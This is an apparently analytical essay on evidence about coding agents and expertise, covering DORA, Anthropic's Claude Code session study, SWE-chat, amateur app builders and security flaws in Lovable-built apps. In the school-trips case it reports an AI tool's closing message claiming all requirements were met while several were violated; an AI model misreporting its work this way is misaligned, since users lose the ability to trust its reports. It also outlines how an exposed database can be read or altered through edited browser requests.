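*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from Google's DORA research programme, describes AI as an "amplifier" of organisations rather than people. It says that AI magnifies the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. By this account, companies gain most from AI if they already have good internal tools, clear workflows and teams that work towards the same goals. Without these, one team's gains are lost in confusion later in the process.

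The claim is plausible, since faster coding only lengthens the queue at a company that takes two weeks to review each change. But 95% of the people DORA surveyed between 13 June and 21 July 2025 already used AI, so there were few non-users to compare them with. People at well-run companies may also give more positive answers about everything, including AI. A survey at a single point in time cannot show whether AI widened the difference between two companies or the difference was already there.

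Data on what teams produced can test the claim better. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes the company's own records of more than 10,000 developers, in which those using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while organisation-wide measures of delivery stayed flat. The flat result would fit DORA's view if strong companies improved and weak ones got worse by a similar amount, but it would also fit AI making no difference to delivery anywhere. To tell these apart, researchers would have to rank organisations by their performance before they adopted AI and follow each group afterwards. Without such a ranking, it is too easy to blame any company's failure to gain on poor foundations.

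This evidence also involves commercial interests. Google sells AI coding tools. So do GitHub and GitLab, which IT Revolution's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a talk about the report, names as research partners. Jellyfish, a gold sponsor, says in *AI as Amplifier* that almost 5,000 people answered the survey. Jellyfish and Faros sell software that helps managers track engineering teams, so they benefit from a report that tells companies to look beyond the AI tool to the whole organisation.

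### Robot engineers who were new to agents

Fares and Herbold (2026) spent two days, eight weeks apart, observing a company for which agents did not work. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German firm that programs industrial robots, did typical jobs with and without an agent. They had 7 to 14 years' experience with the simulation software they used. On each day they worked with the agent for half the time and without it for the other half. They swapped on the second day, which one engineer missed.

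The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Their team lead also rated the programs they made with the agent as working less well. The agent did as well as the engineers alone on only one job, writing movements between every pair of a set of positions, which is simple but very repetitive.

Much of the trouble came from how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it often rewrote whole sections of code. The conversations grew so long that the agent drifted away from solutions it had already got right. The researchers had given it three ready-made routines for common jobs, but the engineers had to call them up themselves and did so only once on the first day. The agent also could not see the simulated robot, so it could not check whether a movement looked right.

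Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. On the second day, the engineers finished only one task with the agent. The engineer who used AI almost daily did it in 15 minutes, the same time the most experienced robot engineer took without AI. The engineer who rarely or never used AI finished nothing with the agent on either day. The evidence is thin because it rests on a handful of tasks, and the engineers did not finish more with the agent after eight weeks in which they could practise. Their code followed the company's standards better, but by then the researchers had also given the agent the programming manual.

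The setup also limited the agent. The firm's customers do not allow their data on outside servers, so the researchers ran Claude Code on a single local machine with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A stronger model with a view of the simulation might have helped the same engineers much more. The researchers call the work a case study, and the team lead knew which programs the agent had helped to write.

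The result still goes against the idea that expertise alone makes an agent useful. These engineers could write the code, specify the job and recognise a wrong movement, but they had not learned when to hand over a task, when to make a small edit themselves and when to start a new conversation. Because all four were senior, the study cannot show how someone who was good with agents but new to robots would have done.

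## Domain expertise compared with a coding background

The robot engineers at AKE Technologies knew their field and could also program, so their results can't show which kind of knowledge matters more when directing an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to separate the two, using records of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its researchers conclude that understanding the problem matters much more to success with the agent than training in coding.

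If this finding is right, an accountant who cannot write a script is still a skilled user when the script is for her own books. But the finding depends on how well a language model can judge what people know, what they do for a living and whether their sessions succeeded.

### What the model judged

Anthropic had its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only totals across many people. They left out sessions inside other companies' code editors, as well as runs started from a single command, because many of those are part of automated systems.

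The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they tell the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the month-end case it gets wrong. The scale measures command of one task rather than seniority, so the same person can be an expert in one session and a novice in the next.

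The model inferred occupations from clues such as file names, users' vocabulary and documents like legal filings or clinical data. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model inferred an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

The model also classified each session as a success, a partial success, a failure or having no clear goal. The researchers excluded the last group, about 8% of sessions, from the analysis of success. Because a model can overrate success, they added a stricter measure called verified success. A session meets it only if the model judges it a success and also finds at least one hard sign of success in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work or the user saying that the result is right. If the accountant's totals match and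 she closes the window without comment, the model may still judge the session a success, but the session probably won't count as verified.

### Who makes which decisions

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

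In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and the agent takes about ten actions per prompt. The agent takes about eight actions per prompt when users make more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent makes more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Experts got more work out of each prompt. A novice's typical prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% and 63%, compared with 140% and over 400% in the raw figures.

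Users who know what they want usually have to tell the agent without being asked. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted or objected in about half. An accountant who knows that a late bill belongs in the next month will probably have to tell the agent, or notice when the script gets it wrong.

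### Expertise and success

Anthropic compared sessions of the same type, estimated value, subject and month, and separated users in software jobs from everyone else. Within those groups, people with higher expertise ratings did better on every measure:

| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
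| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

"Trouble" means the transcript contains clear signs of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user.

Most of the benefit of expertise comes from a working grasp of the task. Going from novice to intermediate roughly doubles the rate of verified success, and further expertise adds little. About two-thirds of experts' sessions end without verified success, but in most of these the expert got part of what they wanted, or may have got all of it without leaving hard evidence.

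Experts reach verified success about a third of the time and novices about 15%. For at least partial success, the rates are about 91% and 77%. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Anthropic's 400,000-Session Study Actually Tells Engineering Teams About Expertise* mixes the two measures when it reports that experts succeed about 91% of the time and novices about 15%.

Experts hit trouble less often than novices, and their troubled sessions had about twice the estimated value of novices', so they were probably stuck on harder problems. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the difference in recovery rates. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the recovery rates may understate the experts' advantage.

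### Why occupation made so little difference

Among sessions that changed at least one line of code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of software workers on verified success.

Expertise can have a large effect while occupation has a small one because people mostly bring the agent work they understand. Suppose that novices reach verified success 15% of the time and everyone else 30%. If novices account for 5% of sessions in software occupations and 30% in other occupations, the average success rates are about 29% and 26%, even though expertise doubles the chance of success. The novice shares are invented, but the result is close to the 30% and 26% that Anthropic found across all sessions.

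The word "amateur" can mean someone who has never learned to program or someone who does not understand the problem. The accountant who automates her own invoices is an amateur only in the first sense. If she asks the same agent for a booking site for a tennis club she has never visited, she is an amateur in both senses, and Anthropic's results suggest that she will do much worse. The students in Zurich who built apps without seeing the code also had unfamiliar tasks, and among them computer science knowledge did predict better results.

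The occupational comparison does not show, however, that programmers and non-programmers do equally well. A biologist who has written statistical code for ten years belongs to a non-software occupation, and a freelance programmer working on a law firm's contracts might be classified as a lawyer because of the file names. Cases like these mix programmers with non-programmers and make the gap look smaller. The 30% of sessions with no occupation may also include hobbyists whose files give no clue to their jobs, who are some of the main people in the dispute about amateurs.

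Success also depends on what the person set out to do. The accountant needs a script that adds up last quarter's invoices correctly, while an engineer might need to restructure a payment system without breaking it. Anthropic adjusted the expertise results for the type and estimated value of the work, but it presents the occupational figures as simple shares of sessions. Engineers could therefore have success rates similar to those of other occupations because they attempt harder tasks.

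Even so, such comparisons are scarce. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) notes that most earlier findings about experience come from separate studies of professionals or computing students, not from direct comparisons of non-developers, novices and professionals. Anthropic's data do at least show that many people outside software jobs finish coding tasks they chose themselves.

### Changes over seven months

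The gap between occupations stayed at five points from October to April while success rates rose in both groups, so the relative difference shrank slightly. The mix of users also changed, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Outside software, management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest. If newcomers are less successful at first, their arrival could have hidden an improvement among earlier users.

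People also used the agent for different things by the end:

| Share of sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

The fall in repair work could mean that agents made fewer mistakes, or that people brought them more work with nothing to repair.

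Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The estimate rose most for building new software, by about 43%. The researchers treat the prices as a rough way to compare tasks, because sessions correspond only loosely to freelance jobs. The increase still suggests that people were handing over larger jobs, as Johnston and colleagues found among Codex users.

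### Does success make people look like experts?

The most serious objection to the expertise result is that the same transcript provides both the rating and the outcome.

Suppose two accountants know their work equally well. One has a clean file of invoices, so the agent finishes after two clear instructions. The other's file has dates in three formats, and she spends an hour asking why the totals are wrong while the agent explains things to her. A model reading the transcripts could easily rate the first accountant more expert because the task went well, although only the files differed.

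The expertise rating and verified success are also linked more directly. If a user asks the agent to run tests, the request can raise the rating, and the passing tests can provide the hard evidence that verified success requires. A novice may get an equally good script but never ask for a check, and so miss both the higher rating and the evidence. This can't explain the whole result, because novices also did worse on partial success, which does not require hard evidence.

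Corrections can affect the results in the opposite direction. A user who corrects the agent looks more expert, but objecting to its work also counts as a sign of failure. So some experts' "troubled" sessions may be ordinary sessions with a demanding user, and those would be easier to rescue than a novice's session full of errors.

Anthropic's adjustments are meant to account for experts choosing different tasks, but they cannot show what a person knew before the session began. They also rely on a model's estimate of each task's value. METR tested a similar method by having a model judge from transcripts how long tasks would have taken without AI. The model's estimates correlated well with 34 human estimates (.83 on a logarithmic scale), but on average they were accurate only to within a factor of two or three. If Anthropic's estimates have errors that large, its adjusted comparisons could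 still include quite different tasks.

The researchers also checked the model's labels against Claude Code's automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code. The labels matched those of a stronger model in most sessions, but two models can agree because both mistake a smooth session for an expert user. Anthropic acknowledges that the labels are hard to validate and that some sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

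SWE-chat provides an outside check on the model Anthropic used. Baumann and colleagues had people label 100 sessions and compared several models' labels with theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with the human labels for success, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people scoring independently reached only 0.50, but the model had an easier comparison because the researchers had averaged the human scores or resolved disagreements between them.

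The same model was the worst of 11 at classifying users as demanding experts, vague requesters, people who keep changing their minds, or other. It matched the human label 46% of the time, compared with 69% for the best models, while two people agreed with each other 79% of the time. Anthropic used a five-point scale instead of these categories and may have written better instructions for its ratings, but the results suggest that the model is better at rating how a session went than at rating the person directing it. If its mistakes about users are random, they will make expertise look less important than it is, but if it tends to rate users as more expert because their sessions succeeded, expertise will look more important than it is.

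Rating users before the outcome is known would largely solve this problem. Researchers could have a model read only the opening request, or test people beforehand, as Thorgeirsson and colleagues did. Baumann and colleagues found that users behaved like their usual type in 74.5% of sessions, so the labels seem to reflect some lasting habits. But each session also counted toward the user's usual type, which inflates the figure.

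*SWE-DIVE* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the user, simulating users who behaved like the three main types in SWE-chat. The agents' success rates were similar with all three, though slightly lower with the vague user. This is not evidence against Anthropic's result, because the test had only 11 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by nine points.

### Expertise in what?

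Even if the rating does measure something about the user, it may not be domain expertise. A good manager in any field gives precise instructions, asks for checks and corrects mistakes. Managers also had the highest rate of verified success of any occupational group, slightly above people in software occupations. Anthropic suggests that managers' skills may transfer to directing an agent, or that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which can count as evidence of success.

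Experience with agents could also raise the rating. The AKE robot engineers were new to agents, so a model rating their transcripts might have put them well below the top of the scale.

A prompt may not be in the user's own words. *RealSWE* examined the opening requests in an earlier release of SWE-chat and found that text from agents or tools made up more than half of them. A novice can paste a detailed brief written by a chatbot into Claude Code, and the model would have trouble telling it from an expert's request.

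Anthropic's hiring suggests that general judgement is becoming more valuable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical domain expertise and implementation. This doesn't directly contradict the session study, since "technical domain expertise" is narrower than knowing how a tax refund works. Still, some of the advantage the study credits to domain knowledge could come from being good at deciding and delegating.

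### People who chose the tool

The accountants in Anthropic's data chose to try Claude Code, so they are probably more comfortable with computers than other accountants and more likely to have a problem suited to it.

Such self-selection can make a big difference. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work higher. Anthropic also ran a randomised trial among social scientists who had not yet adopted an agent, giving 400 of them access to Claude Code for two months and surveying them and a control group over six months. Those with access used AI more for analysis and data cleaning and started 14% more empirical projects, but they did not submit or post more papers.

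Six months may be too short for new projects to become papers. But the contrast suggests that people who seek out agents differ from those who don't, and would have had some of their success anyway. The 29% rate of verified success outside software therefore does not show how often an average accountant or lawyer would succeed if their employer gave them an agent.

### After the session ends

Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone used the code after the session. A program the user committed may have gone unused or failed a week later.

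The software that records the sessions in SWE-chat also tracks which lines the developers keep. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, the share was 65%. Baumann and colleagues say the higher share could mean that the agent's work was closer to what users wanted, or that users checked it less carefully.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's measure of success, especially when comparing occupations. If the accountant confirms her totals, and neither she nor the agent mentions the exposed bank password, her session can count as a verified success. An engineer might have spotted the problem and spent another hour on it. Success rates cannot measure the value of a coding background if its main benefit is finding faults that would otherwise go unmentioned.

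### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its market grows if people in every profession can use the tool almost as well as software engineers. The company did publish results less helpful to sales, including the low rate of verified success among novices and the lack of extra papers in the social science trial. But it chose the questions and measures, and outsiders cannot examine the private transcripts. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that studies by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions, and describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use and analysed the results while Anthropic collected the data.

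No outside group appears to have repeated the expertise analysis. Anthropic used examples from the SWE-chat dataset to illustrate its levels of expertise but did not test the result on them. Other researchers could, because the dataset is public and Anthropic has published the full instructions it gave the model. They could rate each user's expertise from the opening request alone and check whether the rating still predicts success. SWE-chat would be less useful for comparing occupations because it includes only developers who share their code publicly. It also omits sessions in which the user discarded all of the agent's work.

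## What people without programming training build

Anthropic's session records show many people outside software jobs completing coding tasks, but they don't show how many had never programmed or whether anyone used the results. App-building companies publish counts of newcomers, and a few researchers have looked closely at what amateurs make. Coding agents seem to greatly expand amateurs' ability to build small private tools, but the effect is much less certain for software that strangers rely on.

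### How many newcomers there are

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold on personal accounts and 189-fold on organisations' accounts. Both groups were probably small at first, because Codex began as a tool for programmers. During those months OpenAI also released desktop apps, opened Codex to free accounts and added features for office work. Even so, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of people active on personal ChatGPT or Codex accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

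These multiples are weak evidence of how many amateurs build software. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users, of whom about 20%, or roughly a million, were "knowledge workers". They mainly made things like reports and spreadsheets. Personal users, who use Codex for hobbies and household finances, made up just over 5%, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets*. Neither group includes amateurs who mainly build apps, because OpenAI's classifier counts them as developers.

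Codex use among OpenAI's own staff suggests more directly that coding agents open up programming to people in other jobs. Engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work that employees in business jobs did with Codex. But these employees have unlimited use of the tool, and they also have training sessions and colleagues who helped to build it.

Lovable, a Swedish service that builds working web apps from a chat, is aimed at amateurs. Its users had created over 10 million projects by July 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025), and more than 70 million by September 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm. In Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of builders described their role as non-technical, and 8 in 10 hoped to earn money from what they made.

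These are all company figures, and The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* notes that nobody has audited them. People in non-technical roles, such as founders or designers, may have learned to program years ago. The count also covers every project created, including those abandoned within hours. Lovable's projects drew an average of 720 million visits a month. That is about 14 visits a month for each of the 50 million projects that existed by June 2026, though a few projects probably get most of the visits.

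Some Lovable users have earned five- and six-figure sums, but the company did not say how many. Co-founder Anton Osika has said that many of the users who make money have a decade or more of experience (ShiftMag, *Lovable’s Co-Founder on Why Developers Use a Platform Made for Non-Technical Users*), so they may not be typical newcomers.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. This figure doesn't show whether the tools were reliable, or whether amateurs or the organisation's own engineers built them.

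### Amateurs were programming before agents

Researchers have studied amateur software for decades as end-user programming. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard definition, under which people program to support goals in their own field and mainly for personal use. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a professional who writes a script to sort family photos is also an end-user programmer.

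The spreadsheet is the most successful form of end-user programming. A formula that adds up a column and applies a tax rate is a small program, and since VisiCalc appeared in 1979, people who don't consider themselves programmers have written budgets, payrolls and financial models this way. Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers estimated in 2005 that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Forty years ago, then, spreadsheets had already given amateurs some of the access to programming that people now credit to agents.

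Raymond Panko collected audits of spreadsheets in use and found that close to nine in ten contained at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes did no harm, but some were serious. In 2013 a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the spreadsheet behind an influential paper on government debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, and found that one average left out five of the 20 countries. Other choices in the paper affected its result more, but the faulty formula had gone unnoticed for three years. Reinhart and Rogoff knew their subject well, and the number the formula gave looked reasonable.

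Coding agents may make fewer slips than a tired person dragging a formula down a spreadsheet column. But anyone can click on a spreadsheet cell and see the formula, whereas an amateur with a vibe-coded app has files of code that they can't read. Agents also let amateurs build things a spreadsheet can't, such as a public site with accounts and payments, where a mistake can affect other people.

### A teacher's school-trips app

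Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, has no background in software development. Whenever she needed an app, Christian Mancas, a database expert at Ovidius University, wrote it for her. In 2026, after an online course in Google's AI tools, she had Google AI Studio build one for managing school trips. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes the project.

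She wrote a prompt of several hundred words in Romanian that set out the rules. A class has 10 to 27 pupils, a pupil can belong to only one class a year, and only that class's pupils can join its trips. She also listed the reports she wanted, such as which pupils had still not paid the day before a trip. She was a skilled user of Microsoft Access, a database program, and described the menus and forms in its terms. Christian Mancas added four technical instructions. One was to enforce referential integrity, which stops a record from referring to something that does not exist, such as a trip record that refers to a deleted class.

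The tool built the app in about seven minutes. The app was in excellent Romanian and came with plausible sample pupils and real schools and tourist sites. When a user enrolled pupils in a class, the list showed only those who were at least six and not yet in a class that year. The app also prevented duplicate entries for pupils and schools.

The two then spent more than 24 working hours testing it. She tried out its functions, while he examined the database design and the queries. They found faults of several kinds:

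| What they found | What the request had said |
|---|---|
| Typing a birth date by hand got around the age limits, even with a date in the future | Pupils must be born after 2013 and at least six when they enrol |
| The on-screen list of unpaid fees showed every pupil on a trip | List pupils who had not paid |
| The trip totals appeared one column away from their headings | Give totals for each trip |
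| The result was a web app that they could not download | Build an Access application |
| A class could book the same trip twice on one day | Nothing, deliberately |
| A trip could take place in the year 1 | Nothing, because the rule seemed obvious |
| Most lists were in no useful order | Nothing |

The tool had reported in its closing message that it followed all the requirements. Three of the seven faults in the table came from unwritten rules, as the amplification argument would predict. The other four violated explicit requirements, so a better specification would not have prevented them.

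Mancas and Mancas do not report any corrections. They planned to send the list of faults back to Google AI Studio and describe the new version in a later paper. The case therefore shows that a teacher can get a first version, but not whether she could get its faults fixed.

They conclude that the tool can give non-programmers the apps they need "without expert help", which goes further than their evidence, because an expert contributed to the request and inspected the database. He also wrote his own Access version from the same specification in about four hours, a sixth of the time they spent testing the AI's version, though they don't say how long they tested his. However, the faults in the table all show up in use, and a patient teacher who knew the rules could have found them without reading any code. Neither the request nor the tests they describe covered who could open the app, which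 matters a great deal once it holds real children's names and birth dates.

### What breaks when features are added

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) tested what goes wrong when AI systems keep changing an app after the first version. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each followed scripted requests to build an app, add a feature, reorganise the app and then change a feature. Each did this with a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. After every stage, the researchers compared the app by hand with expectations they had written beforehand.

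Researchers found 23 distinct failures in the apps, with at least one in each app and at least one from each system. The apps still ran, and most of the failures gave no error message.

Several failures happened because carrying out a later request undid an earlier one. The scheduler limited each speaker to one slot. When the researchers asked to allow several speakers per slot, which didn't conflict with that limit, all three systems dropped it. After the researchers asked to turn the task board into a whiteboard, the cards no longer showed each task's status, and a task could jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier request had forbidden.

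Other faults were there from the start. In all three galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture. The galleries also saved favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload different pictures were marked as favourites. Two of the task boards had an area labelled for setting cards aside, but dropping a card there did nothing.

A user would notice the wrong picture within seconds, but would notice the lost rule against double-booking speakers only by trying to double-book one after an unrelated change. To catch every error of this kind, they would have to check every rule after every change. Professional teams write automatic tests to do this. An amateur can ask the agent to write such tests, but first has to know that a change can break old features.

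Asking a model to look for faults helps, though the model misses some. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four apps, and the best of three language models found 26. Their checker, in which users click on parts of the app to state what an action should change, found all 30. That comparison favours the checker, because the researchers planted faults of the kind it can detect. The checker could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally.

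The researchers wrote the requests themselves and never asked for repairs, whereas a real user would have got some of these faults fixed. They also required plain code without the frameworks that many web apps use, which may have made the task harder. But they had written down what each app should do, which many amateurs never do.

### Knowing the risk and checking for it

For *From Prompting to Verification*, researchers asked 162 vibe coders what they do about such faults. They recruited the participants in early 2026 through Prolific, a site that finds people for studies. A third were professionals, a third were novices who had taken courses or done small projects, and a third were non-developers with no formal training or professional experience in programming.

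The non-developers' answers are good evidence that vibe coding lets more people build software. They agreed more strongly than professionals that it let them build software they could not have built otherwise, and 46% of them never code any other way. Most used it for hobbies or personal projects, and 28% used it for work. About half had made small scripts, and nearly a third had made web or mobile apps, compared with 37% of professionals.

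All three groups had similar opinions of the code, with no significant difference on any of six questions about quality. They thought it was useful for quick prototypes and sometimes clean, but often flawed and likely to look right even when it had deeper problems.

About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to send the agent another prompt when something failed, instead of debugging it themselves, and to give up because they could not understand the code.

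The researchers call this a "perception-action gap". People without training know that the code may be wrong, but are less able to find the errors or do anything about them. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not help them much, because they already believe it.

The gap is narrower than the figures on checking suggest. The groups in the survey did not differ significantly in whether they said they ran code without checking it or tested it carefully first. Group membership also no longer predicted any of the three behaviours that had differed once the researchers controlled for how long people had vibe coded, how many hours a week they did it, and how much they coded without AI. People who coded more without AI checked more often. This suggests that practice is the cause, though practice is also most of what separates a professional from a non-developer.

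These answers are all self-reported. Professionals know they are supposed to check and may exaggerate how often they do, while amateurs may not count trying out the app as checking. Similar answers about quality may only mean that everyone has heard the same warnings, since the survey questions covered fragile code in general and not specific problems such as exposed passwords. People also classified themselves inconsistently. Of 96 people whom the researchers could match to an earlier screening question, 25 had put themselves in a different group four weeks before. The non-developers mostly used ChatGPT, with three of the 54 using Claude and one using Cursor, so their answers may reflect experience with chatbots more than with agents.

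### Software for oneself, for a group and for the public

The evidence is strongest for tools that people make for themselves. Seehorn and colleagues gave blind and low-vision people ProgramAT, a phone app for describing tools that use the camera. GitHub Copilot wrote the code, and users could immediately try the tool and ask for changes. Over two months, five people made 37 tools in 68 rounds of work. Some met needs that no commercial product covered, such as picking out an Uber on the street or interpreting hand gestures.

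Only the user knew exactly what they needed, and nobody was going to start a company to supply it. But the tools were prototypes, and the people who made them, whom the researchers describe as tech-savvy, used an interface and templates the researchers had prepared. The tools were also unusually hard to check, because a person who cannot see the street cannot easily tell whether a tool has found the right car.

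Who uses a home-made tool matters partly because building it is only one of the costs. Malo and colleagues also count checking the tool, moving data into it, hosting it, maintaining it and the expected cost of failures. Agents have clearly cut the cost of building. The other costs are close to nothing for a packing-list app, whose maker can ask for a repair when it fails, but they grow with every person who depends on the tool and cannot repair it.

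The school-trips app is a fair example of what an amateur can make for a small group. The builder knows the rules, and the users are colleagues who can complain to her in person. This makes up for much of the missing training, and offices have run on amateur spreadsheets under the same arrangement for decades. But Mancas and Mancas do not report that any school has used the app, so the case shows that an amateur can get close to a useful group tool, with a day or more of testing still to do. The main new danger is exposing other people's data, because the app is on the web and a spreadsheet usually isn't.

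Amateurs can put software in front of the public, as Lovable's visitor numbers show, but evidence that they can keep it working is harder to find. Fortune (2025) described many of Lovable's users as casual creators of simple tools or prototypes, and Siddeeq and colleagues found that their sources reported prototyping more often than production use. Earlier research that Malo and colleagues cite found more new apps in software marketplaces without a matching rise in use. Security audits look for hidden faults, which an amateur is least likely to discover by using the app.

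Lovable could answer much of this from its own records. It would need to take a random sample of projects by people who had never programmed, follow the projects for a year, and publish how many were still running, how many people besides the builder used each one, and how many had needed professional repair.

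## The difference between a working program and a robust product

A program works if it does what its maker expects when they try it. A robust product must also keep working when strangers use it, when something breaks, and after other people have changed it. Coding agents have made working programs much easier to produce, so the dispute about skill is now largely about how much of the work of making them robust an agent does without being asked.

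### What a demonstration leaves out

Suppose the tennis club's secretary has finished her booking site and shows it to the committee. She logs in, books court 2 for Tuesday at six, and the booking appears in the list. The site could still lack five things that a product needs:

| Need | What could be wrong with the site | Why the committee doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour in unusual cases | Two members can book the same court at the same moment | One person makes one booking |
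| Security | A stranger can read or cancel other people's bookings | The secretary only looks at her own |
| Recovery from failure | The only backup sits on the same disk as the bookings | Nothing breaks during the meeting |
| Data protection | The site keeps the phone numbers of people who left years ago | The members in the demonstration are invented |
| Code that others can change | The cancellation rule appears in four different files | Nobody asks for a change |

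The double booking happens because the site first checks whether the court is free and then saves the booking. If two members press the button at almost the same time, both checks can finish before the site saves either booking, and both members get a confirmation. The usual fix is a database rule that refuses a second booking for the same court and hour, but the committee's screen looks the same with or without it.

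Security and data protection overlap, but a site can have one without the other. Even if no intruder could get in, the club would be failing its former members by keeping their details for no reason.

Real use exposes some of these gaps. The two weeks of daily use that Willison looks for might well produce a clash on court 2. They probably wouldn't reveal that strangers can read the members' phone numbers, because a stranger who read them would have no reason to tell the club.

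### An open database behind a working page

The best-documented case of this last fault involves Lovable, whose apps run mostly in the visitor's browser. The browser sends requests straight to a database hosted by an outside company, Supabase. Every visitor's browser uses the same key, which Supabase intends to be public, so the protection has to come from row-level security, the database rules for who may read or change each row.

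On the club's site, the page would request the logged-in member's bookings from the database. Anyone can open the browser's developer tools, copy that request and edit it to cover every row in the table. Row-level security stops the database from returning other members' rows. Without it, the database returns the whole table, even if the page hides those rows. Security specialists call this flaw broken access control, because the program fails to enforce who may do what.

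In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes a flaw he found in March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one request, he could get the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script to try this on 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. They found 303 unprotected points of access in 170 projects, about 10% of those tested. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and the makers' keys to other paid services. The script looked only at homepages, so it would have missed anything behind a login.

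In May, Palmer went back to Linkable and added a record to its database with the payment status "paid", without paying. On the club's site, the same trick would let a stranger book courts for free.

By then Lovable had released a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a project had any row-level rules, not whether they were right. A rule that lets everybody read everything would have passed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

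Palmer worked for Replit, a rival of Lovable, and had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. But an engineer at Palantir independently found and demonstrated the same flaw in April 2025. Lovable's objection may be contractually sound, yet it leaves security to customers who mostly describe themselves as non-technical and may never have heard of row-level security. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the flaw, since Palmer says a Lovable employee maintained Linkable.

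### An audit of 200 apps

Palmer's script looked for one flaw on one company's platform, while Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for every kind of security flaw in apps made with Claude Code or Lovable. They searched GitHub for traces these tools leave, removed tutorials and trivial or enormous projects, and kept only those in which AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 apps, nearly all of them web apps. The median app had about 8,250 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commits.

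The researchers drew 200 web apps at random from the 984 that were live on the internet. Four AI auditors examined each app's code. The researchers merged duplicate reports, and another agent checked which flaws an attacker could exploit. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining case and counted a flaw only if both agreed. To test for missed flaws, they had two outside specialists examine 20 of the apps without seeing the results, who found nothing the auditors had missed.

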